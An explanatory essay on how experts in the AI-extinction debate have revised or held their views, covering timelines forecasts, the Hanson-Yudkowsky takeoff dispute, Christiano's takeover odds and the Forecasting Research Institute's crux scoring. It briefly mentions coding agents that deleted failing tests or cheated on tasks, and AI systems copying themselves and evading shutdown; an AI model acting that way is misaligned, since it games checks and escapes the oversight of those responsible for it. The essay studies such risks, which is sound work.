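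When Griffiths asked for the opposing argument they found most credible, neither Tegmark nor Bengio named one. Tegmark said his pessimism came largely from how flippant society and many researchers had been. He was encouraged that the heads of AI companies had signed a warning about extinction. Bengio said no situation is completely desperate and regulation could make bad outcomes less likely.

Griffiths was partly to blame, because he suggested progress on alignment and regulation as possible answers, and these are ways to avert the danger, not reasons to doubt it. Both men followed his suggestions and explained what gave them hope. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that they saw no merit in the other side's case, especially since Bengio had credited LeCun with good points four years earlier. Still, the skeptics answered more directly, with Mitchell citing bad actors and LeCun citing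 the problem of designing safe AI.

### Hinton's wild guess

In September 2026 Axios quoted Hinton telling CNN that anybody who gives probabilities of this kind "is really just making a wild guess". He had said much the same before, so this is less of a retreat from his 10 to 20% than it sounds. When CBS asked him in March 2023 for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and said it was between 0 and 100%, then settled for "not inconceivable", according to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* reports a 2025 interview in which he gave the same 10 to 20% and called it a "wild guess".

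In the 2025 interview Hinton also said that the chance of AI taking over was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and that nearly all the experts could agree on that, but LeCun's estimate is far below that range and Yampolskiy's is above it. Hinton therefore concedes Gold's objection that nobody can measure the risk, but he remains confident that it isn't tiny, so the concession is of little use to skeptics.

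### One project or a whole economy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky made more specific predictions, which later events can test. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected that some AI would improve itself, over weeks or hours, until it was far smarter than anything else. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to transform the economy, but thought many AIs, their owners and their suppliers would improve together. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's view to the Industrial Revolution, in which each invention gave people a starting point for the next.

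*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* searches about 700 pages of their debate for smaller predictions that bear on whether a single AI could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world. For example, an AI that needs a warehouse full of chips can't do this unnoticed from someone's basement, and no project will stay far ahead for long if improvements spread easily between projects.

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
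|---|---|---|---|
| Which comes first, AI or a digital copy of a human brain? | The brain copy, by a small margin | AI | AI is far ahead |
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising start? | Yes | No | Language models surpassed it without using it |
| What matters more, computing power or better algorithms? | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Algorithms, by a wide margin | Progress took enormous computing power |
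| Will one project's improvements help its rivals? | Yes, as designs converge | Mostly not | Most leading systems share one basic design, and improvements spread |
| What is still missing? | Thousands of small insights | About ten big ones, perhaps fewer | Mostly small refinements |

Yudkowsky was most wrong about computing power. He had roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or possibly 1996. But deep learning took off in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that was trained on graphics chips, which allowed it to be far bigger than it otherwise could have been. Over the next eight years, the computing power that developers used for training doubled about every six months.

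The dispute over the value of human knowledge is harder to judge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the board game Go without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky concluded that our accumulated skills were "crap". Hanson replied that his theory had always allowed for such rapid progress in narrow tools. GPT-4, which is much less narrow, learned from a large share of everything people have written, which fits Hanson's view better.

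*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. One commenter gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on how soon AI would come and how general a single design could be, and Hanson a clear advantage on computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. Other commenters disputed the score on sharing, because developers still mostly retrain models from scratch and language models can't easily pass knowledge to each other directly.

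By 2011 Yudkowsky had granted that chess programs benefited from shared techniques, though he kept his general view, and Hanson had conceded that Cyc might have too little information or have it in the wrong format. A decade later, Yudkowsky told Ngo that a lot of interesting results had come from "people spending huge compute", but he attributed this to the researchers' limitations, not to a basic fact about computer science. He has since called for international limits on large clusters of chips, which would make little sense if computing power hardly mattered. He also said that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued for in 2008, but he counts that error in his own favour against Hanson.

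The main question, whether AI will advance gradually or leap ahead within weeks, is still open. Even Claude Mythos Preview was only months ahead of the trend in hacking, which looks more like the gradual progress Hanson expected than a sudden leap. But AI is also speeding up AI research, which is how Yudkowsky's scenario begins. Christiano, who had argued against Yudkowsky for a gradual transition, may have become less sure of it. According to a commenter in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026), he now sees only a 40% chance of a four-year doubling, presumably of the world economy, before the first one-year doubling.

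### What GPT-4 did to the genie

In Yudkowsky's old parable "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and the genie throws her out. Soares, now president of MIRI, used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in a 2017 talk. Mickey tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

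GPT-4 doesn't usually follow instructions so literally that it defeats their purpose. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett distinguished the problem of specifying a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would from the problem of making an AI care about that function. He argued that MIRI had presented both as hard and that GPT-4 was well on the way to solving the first, since anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and usually get a sensible answer. He thought people at MIRI should therefore expect alignment to be easier than they had before.

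Soares and Yudkowsky replied that the hard problem had always been getting an AI to care about human values, rather than to understand them. Soares recalled people assuming that an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because all of it has to get into the machine's preferences. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful parts if the machine could work but don't bring it much closer.

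The old documents support both sides to some extent. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda said that a system smart enough to figure out the intended goals wouldn't necessarily pursue them, and Barnett never denied this. But Soares had also written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human, which is Barnett's first problem, would be "no easy task", so Barnett was right that MIRI once considered it difficult.

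MIRI conceded something, though less than Barnett wanted. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, said that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would become so good at language before it could match humans in general science, and he called this "an update to some of our models of AI". In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised the line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". That fits the early fear that AI would understand people too late for this to help, but researchers have had several years to work with systems that understand people. The concession is about the order in which abilities arrive, and critics can use it as a premise.

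A language model's understanding of what is good may make alignment much easier, depending on what researchers can do with it. One commenter pointed out that a program could also phone a random stranger and ask what is good, and that nobody thinks this would solve any part of alignment. Another replied that a stranger would be slower than the machine and wouldn't know the context, whereas a language model built into the machine could share the machine's knowledge. This is a good reply about understanding, but it doesn't show that the machine would act on the model's advice.

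A later reviewer of Barnett's post, who seems to belong to the same community as Yudkowsky, was more forthcoming than anyone at MIRI. The reviewer wrote that "we updated our beliefs" between about 2007 and 2023, having once thought it impossible to safely extract even approximate human values in a convenient form. The reviewer also found the first replies to Barnett defensive. Barnett himself conceded, a year after his post, that he had been "too careless" with his language. He restated his claim as one about behaviour, saying that language models usually do what the user meant instead of taking the words to an extreme. The restated claim is clearer and true of most ordinary requests, but it fits less well with the agents that cheated on their tasks in the summer of 2026.

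### Replies to critics of the book

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone, no matter who builds it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, called the book the closest thing to a canonical case for AI doom, but thought a book with that title should be full of evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares don't appear to have conceded any major point to their critics, though others on their side have conceded smaller ones.

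One concession was about an analogy with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to reproduce, yet they invented contraceptives, and the book's defenders expect training to produce AI with similarly unintended goals. The philosopher Will MacAskill criticised this analogy in a review. Max Harms disagreed with MacAskill's overall verdict but accepted that the analogy was imperfect and "of limited value", not least because evolution wasn't trying to achieve anything. This weakens one argument for the book's conclusion but doesn't contradict it.

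Bensinger's reply to MacAskill looks like a larger concession, but he used a lower chance of ruin only for the sake of argument, to show that even an optimist should reject the race to build superintelligence. He argued that it is hard to be more than 90% confident in a whole series of claims, which leaves at least a "double-digit chance" that the race ends in ruin. If safety requires five things to go right and each has a 97% chance, for example, all five go right only 86% of the time, so the chance of ruin is 14%. MacAskill answered that the book didn't argue for a 10% chance of ruin (*A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* includes the exchange). He was right, since the chance of each thing going right would have to fall to about 40% before ruin became 99% likely.

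The book's defenders also no longer rest their case on a sudden leap. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a commenter argues that people can learn only from failures they survive, and that methods which worked earlier must still work once failures become fatal, however gradually AI reaches that stage. A critic quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED* found the case "maybe plausible" without a sudden leap but couldn't see how it could be certain. The critic seems right, because gradual progress gives researchers more chances to find mistakes but doesn't guarantee that the last step will resemble the earlier ones. Commenters disagree about whether the defenders have retreated. One in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* remembers MIRI's writing as predicting a leap within days or months, while another says that Yudkowsky's main paper from 2008 was deliberately noncommittal about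 speed.

A commenter in the same thread made a clearer concession. The commenter had defended Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that there was no known way to train a system to care about things in the world, as opposed to what its inputs show. For example, a coding model that deletes failing tests cares more about the test report than about the program. The commenter admitted to leaning towards the view that future superintelligences will care about the real world, but still held that nobody knows, or can reliably choose, what today's models want. The opponent accepted both of these narrower claims.

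Soares also co-wrote a paper that reports a result that doesn't help his case. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares discuss the book at Harvard. Among the 89 who answered both before and after, the median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% to 70%. But of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better placed to consider an objection Kestin had raised, that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human data. They acknowledge that two people are far too few to establish this.

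### How the two sides' concessions differ

LeCun and Zador conceded premises that Russell could use in his argument. Bengio, Hinton and Yudkowsky have mainly conceded points about the evidence and about their own confidence, such as that GPT-4 is harmless, that computing power is important and that any p(doom) is unreliable. These concessions weaken Bengio's and Hinton's arguments less, because someone who argues for precaution can admit to not knowing much, while a skeptic who calls the risk negligible has to be fairly sure of it. Yudkowsky and Soares also have to be fairly sure of their claim, given the title of their book, and they have conceded less about their confidence than Bengio or Hinton.

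Hardly anyone has conceded that their conclusion was wrong. Bengio and Hinton changed their views most clearly, both becoming more alarmed in 2023. No equally prominent figure in these debates has moved as far the other way. That is some evidence for the concerned side, but it may partly reflect who keeps talking, since researchers who stop worrying about extinction have less reason to debate it.

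## How did the dispute move to when powerful AI will arrive?

Because most of these debaters accept that machines will eventually outsmart people, much of their argument is now about when. Bengio and Christiano came to expect powerful AI much sooner than they once had, while *AI 2027* pushed its dates back in 2025.

### The date that nobody set in Toronto

All four speakers at the 2023 Munk Debate argued about when AI would become a threat, though the motion included no timeframe. By Byrnes's account, Tegmark and Bengio thought superhuman AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years, partly because of progress in language models. LeCun expected human-level AI over the same period, but from other research such as his own. Mitchell thought that language models and LeCun's programme would both fail, and that dangerous AI would not come in the foreseeable future, though she didn't say how many years that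 was.

LeCun was closer to his opponents than to his debate partner, Mitchell, on when powerful AI would arrive. This was easy to miss because he and Mitchell were equally dismissive of chatbots.

Timing was also the subject on which Byrnes had the most complaints about his own side. He thought Bengio came very close to conceding that people should worry only if superhuman AI is less than 20 years away. That concession would have let Mitchell win by disputing the date alone. Bengio probably didn't mean it, because he had told Griffiths that he would be worried even if superhuman AI were 20 years off. Byrnes agrees with Mitchell that language models are a dead end, but he is still worried.

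### Why a late date doesn't remove the risk

Byrnes's meteor, due in 2123, would be a threat from the day astronomers found it. The late date would give people longer to deflect it, but the meteor would do just as much damage if they failed. Similarly, if superhuman AI is 80 years away, there is time to prepare, but that doesn't show the machine will be safe.

A commenter objected that astronomers can calculate a meteor's path and independent space agencies can check the result, whereas nobody can do this for AI. This does weaken the comparison, but the same uncertainty makes late dates for AI as unreliable as early ones. A skeptic who dismisses the risk because powerful AI is far off therefore needs to be very sure of a late date. If there is a 10% chance of superhuman AI within 20 years, and a 10% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, the risk over those 20 years is already 1%.

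Byrnes thought nobody should be 99% sure that any particular advance in AI is more than 30 years away, or that it is less than 30 years away. Thirty years before the debate, deep learning was obscure and people boasted about home computers with eight megabytes of memory. He also pointed out that plenty of researchers work on things other than language models, such as causal reasoning and intuitive physics, so the failure of one approach wouldn't stop the others. He thought 30 years was well within the foreseeable future, since climate policy routinely looks further ahead.

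The arrival date still matters a great deal for policy, because two people who agree completely about the danger could disagree about a pause if they expect different dates. Suppose researchers need 15 years to learn how to control superhuman AI. If it arrives in 40 years, they have 25 years to spare, and slowing AI down would sacrifice its benefits for very little gain. If it arrives in five years, they are ten years short, and AI would have to be delayed or the research sped up.

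### Who has moved since the debate?

LeCun has changed his position slightly, though not on when powerful AI will arrive. In July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI wasn't smart enough to control humanity (Park, 2026, in the Korean outlet iNews24). But he also said that current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, whereas in January 2024 he had told TIME that such systems couldn't invent anything at all.

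The exception is a real concession, because mathematics and software are a large part of what goes into building better AI. LeCun answered in Seoul that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so a superhuman machine can't suddenly appear. But gradual progress can also be fast. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long tasks can get before AI usually fails at them, based on the time a skilled person would need. That length used to double about every seven months. For models released in 2024 and 2025, it doubled about every three and a half months, or roughly tenfold a year (*METR Time Horizons*).

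Marcus, writing in 2026, rejected only the idea that humans might be gone in five years, so he and Bengio could both be right about timing. Bengio's main shift came before the debate, when he went from "not for tomorrow" in 2019 to a few years or a few decades in 2023. The period he and Tegmark gave in Toronto, 2028 to 2043, hasn't begun yet, so no event so far could have refuted it. Mitchell's claim is harder to test because "the foreseeable future" has no end date, though rapid progress makes her claim less plausible.

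### What a median hides

The three *AI 2027* authors who signed the joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor have been more specific about timing. They published their median dates for strong AGI and revised them within about seven months. Asterisk gives both the original and revised dates.

| Author | Median at publication, April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
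| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

All three dates moved later by more time than had passed since the earlier forecasts. The authors attributed this to events since April and to improvements in their forecasting model. Skeptics can fairly count the change as a concession, because a scenario in which strong AGI arrives in 2027 had alarmed many readers. But when the authors published that scenario, none of them had 2027 as their median forecast. They considered it plausible but faster than they expected.

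A forecaster's median is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that strong AGI will have arrived. It doesn't show how widely they spread the probability around that date. For example, two forecasters could both give a median of 2033. One might be fairly confident and put only a 5% chance on strong AGI before 2029, while the other might be very unsure and put 30% before 2029 and another 30% after 2060. A government that needs until 2029 to prepare should be far more worried by the second forecast. The second forecaster also wouldn't be very surprised if strong AGI still hadn't arrived by the end of 2060.

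The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, updated its model again in December 2025. Two months later, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, 2026) reduced that model to eight parameters. Kwa's date of about 2032 falls among the AI Futures authors' medians, but it refers to automating nearly all AI research and development, which may not coincide with strong AGI. The agreement is also weak confirmation, because Kwa started from their model.

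### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to settle part of their disagreement by forecasting something they could check within a few years. In November 2021 they discussed whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%. Christiano gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem in any of those years.

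They had trouble finding anything to bet on besides the Olympiad. They disagreed mostly about how suddenly AI would transform the world, and Yudkowsky would win some bets about that only when the world was about to end, too late for the winnings to be of much use.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano said in advance how much he would change his mind if an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", meaning a very abrupt transition, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He expected to change these estimates less if an AI won gold in only some of the years without solving the hardest problems.

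In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems at the International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. According to the announcement in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. Neither model solved the sixth problem, so Christiano's 4% forecast that an AI would solve the hardest problem held up better than his 8% forecast that one would win gold.

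He had also set out what would count as losing. In what appears to be his comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he promised to concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI had answered enough questions fully correctly. The market later resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed the result. Few other concessions in these debates followed terms the loser had written down beforehand.

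Yudkowsky's victory was smaller than it sounds, because he also thought gold was unlikely. He had merely thought it twice as likely as Christiano did. Christiano called this "1 bit of epistemic credit", where each bit doubles the weight that an observer gives one forecaster relative to the other:

0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2.

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained much less, since 0.92 ÷ 0.84 is only about 1.1. Because one did win, an observer who had trusted Christiano four times as much as Yudkowsky before the contest should still trust him twice as much. Christiano thought even one bit might be too many, because neither man had considered the question carefully and his own forecast was mostly an intuition about a field he had never worked in. A commenter thought most people in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%.

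The problems that year were also a poor test. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) found that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was one of the three most difficult since 2000. Observers would have learned more from a problem of intermediate difficulty. By late 2026 AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics, which is much stronger evidence of ability than any school contest. But the bet didn't cover such results, and neither man had committed in advance to how much they would change his mind.

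### A steeper line in 2026

The newest evidence about timing comes from pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers measure it before they train the model to reason or answer questions. If the model consistently gives the correct next token a probability of one in two, its "perplexity" is 2, as though it were guessing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the loss as the logarithm of this number.

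In November 2026 OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 and all measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is about seven times as fast.

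This doesn't mean that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although models improved enormously. They improved largely through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results and that pretraining loss doesn't measure. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. If ability can rise steeply while the loss stays flat, a steep fall in the loss may not mean a steep rise in ability.

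In another note, dated 5 December, METR tried to explain why two broad capability indices show no such break in 2026. It hypothesised that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to Techkoll (2026), a Swedish technology site. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve was a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubted it.

The most plausible deflationary explanation of the steep line came from a forum user in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and around March 2026 it released a model that combined two years of research. On this view, the steep line shows a company catching up, which it can do only once. The user called this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticized METR for leaving it out. The explanation fits the timing well, and if it is right, the line should flatten when the backlog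 runs out. Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's loss curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), so researchers can now start to check whether other companies' models follow the same pattern.

OpenAI's models got better at prediction in 2026, even if the company was only catching up. The figures are therefore some reason to expect powerful AI sooner, but they are weak evidence for any particular date.

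### Christiano's three years

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, a public series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts in Toronto, from 9 to 11 November 2026, a few days before OpenAI published its figures. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In a takeover, as he defined it, AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as an ordinary person trying to stop the US military (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but takeover and extinction are different events, so his forecast isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

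On a podcast on 16 November, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if the companies don't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said the risk of a takeover in that year is more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if they go at full speed without serious precautions. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a three-year figure of nearly 50% if the companies take no proactive steps. A steady 10% a year would add up to only 27% over three years, so the larger figure reflects the assumption that companies do nothing, an expectation that the danger will grow, or both.

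Christiano has moved further than anyone else in this part of the record. In 2022 he gave transformative AI a 25% chance of arriving by 2040. A year later his estimates were 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano*. He had promised to adopt the 40% figure if an AI won an Olympiad gold, but he reached it well before any AI did. These estimates cover somewhat different kinds of AI, but that can't explain a move from a 15% chance within seven years to a one-in-three chance within one year.

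Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, wanted AI companies to stop improving their algorithms "right now". That advice fits badly with the suspicion of marketing that his board seat might raise, and that Mitchell had about earlier warnings.

Christiano's one-year forecast also allows a sharper test than the Olympiad did. Against a skeptic who gives superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving by November 2027, he would gain about five bits if it arrives, multiplying his weight relative to the skeptic's by 33. If it doesn't, the skeptic would gain only about half a bit, because Christiano also thought it would probably take longer. If the companies slow down, as he wants them to, neither would gain anything, because his forecast assumed that they wouldn't.

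## What changed when skeptics and worried experts argued for eight weeks?

Very little changed. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants to argue about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' fell from 25% to 20%. Several participants who changed their forecasts gave reasons unrelated to the other side's arguments. The project is still useful because participants had to write down what evidence would change their minds, which few people do in a public debate.

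### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried something similar on a larger scale. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, even though the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

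Critics of the tournament had their own explanations for this. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. The 2023 project was partly a test of these complaints. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, considered four explanations for the disagreement: the two groups might not understand each other, might expect different things to happen by 2030, might expect different things in the longer run, or might disagree about matters much wider than AI.

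### Who took part and what they did

All 11 skeptics came from the tournament, where they had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, the institute wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It first took recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker funding the project, then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

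The groups were less uniform than their names suggest. One skeptic started at 3%, and one concerned participant finished at 2.4%.

The project defined an existential catastrophe as either human extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This is narrower than Bostrom's definition because it excludes a permanent AI takeover that leaves enough people alive and the economy running. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to takeovers of that kind.

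The skeptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays and other material on AI risk. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, usually with a moderator, and the two had to summarize each other's views. Participants also argued on a private online forum. Most of the skeptics attended three question sessions with experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

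Their main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known, usually by 2030, and would change someone's estimate of the risk. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned 33 of them into forecasting questions that took about ten minutes each, and participants spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions.

### How far the estimates moved

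The skeptics' median rose by a fifth and the concerned group's fell by a fifth, so the skeptics' change looks tiny mainly because they started so low. But the skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it is doubtful whether they moved towards the concerned group at all.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI since GPT-4's release, and one of them went from 60% to 30%. These three would probably have lowered their estimates even without the project. Another of the six had looked again at how often *Homo sapiens* drove other human species extinct, and found that it was rarer than expected.

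Five skeptics raised their risk estimates, four lowered theirs, and one only corrected a typing error. The largest increase in percentage points, from 0.4% to 1.1%, came from a skeptic who had become concerned about a period when AI would be gaining control over people but not yet clearly superior to them. Another became more worried about instrumental convergence after discussing it, but then lowered their overall estimate because they thought regulation would probably hold back open-source AI.

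One skeptic's forecast started at one in 100 million, the same odds that Tegmark gave for an asteroid wiping out humanity. On a call, the skeptic guessed that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards. The skeptic then realized that the forecast might already be too low. That was good reasoning, because anyone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now. The skeptic raised the forecast tenfold and eventually settled on one in a million.

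Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the changes were small. After the project, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the lists matched well. Concerned participants knew that skeptics thought extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for alarm is mostly theoretical. Skeptics knew that the concerned group thought alignment was hard and that AI companies had reasons to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarize it, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Still, the result counts against Alexander's explanation, at least for these 22 people.

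Participants in other such projects also commonly keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars in other fields who had worked with their opponents. About 34% said beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run studies together and had new data to respond to, whereas the forecasters had only the news and each other's arguments.

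### How to score a crux

A question is a good crux for someone who is unsure of the answer and would change their estimate a lot on learning it. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of an existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and if that happens she will raise her estimate to 28%. This also determines what she should think if it doesn't happen, because the two possibilities have to average out to her present 20%:

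0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% ≈ 20%.

A yes would raise her estimate by 8 points and a no would lower it by 4.3. On average she should expect it to move by

0.35 × 8 + 0.65 × 4.3 ≈ 5.6 points.

The institute didn't score cruxes in percentage points, because it thought that a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. It used a logarithmic measure of how far a new estimate *p* is from an old estimate *q*:

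D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*)).

The value of a question is the average of D over its two answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. For Alice, with logarithms to base 10, this is

0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00266 ≈ 0.0045.

Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score about 0.217. Her question scores about 2% of that, which was typical of the concerned group's best cruxes.

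### Why one question closed so little of the gap

The institute also scored questions by how much closer they would bring two people who disagreed. One of the best questions was whether METR, or a similar evaluator, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild". Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a typical pair of participants, whom they call Blake and Yael.

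| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would push them further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They would agree more only if the answer were no. The institute combined their two forecasts into a 22.2% chance of a yes, so the gap they should expect after learning the answer is

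0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points.

That is about one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 1.2 points, apparently because they found a reduction of about 5% on the logarithmic scale and then applied that percentage to 22.7. By either method, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

No single question could have had a high chance of sharply raising the skeptics' estimates of the risk, because those estimates started so low. If a skeptic puts the risk at 0.1%, there can be at most a 10% chance that new evidence will raise that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already comes to 0.1%. The median skeptic said that a yes from METR would raise their estimate tenfold, to 1%, but thought there was only a 1% chance of a yes.

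People also disagreed about what the same evidence would mean. One concerned participant, whom the report calls Ume, would have lowered their estimate from 60% to 3% if METR had reported these abilities. Ume thought an AI with such abilities would show them to testers only if it was aligned, or if it was clever enough to be dangerous but foolishly revealed it.

Opinions were even more divided on "transformative growth", which meant the world economy growing by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The median concerned participant gave this a 43% chance and the median skeptic 2%, and every skeptic thought it less likely than every concerned participant did. But if it happened, ten of the 22 participants would be more worried, eight would be less worried and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show how powerful AI had become, while others thought it would show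 that people could control powerful AI.

For each group, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda) would say they had halved their risk estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. The skeptics' question was whether the tournament's median superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants meant to copy their peers. More likely, participants thought that anything that convinced people whose judgment they trusted would probably convince them too. This may help explain why skeptics were largely unimpressed when Bengio and Hinton became alarmed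 in 2023.

### Close over a thousand years, far apart this century

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. Powerful AI here means AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. So these skeptics accepted the first two claims in the chain more readily than Mitchell did.

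A participant suggested asking about harms other than extinction and about longer periods. The institute's list of severe harms included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being to below 4 out of 10.

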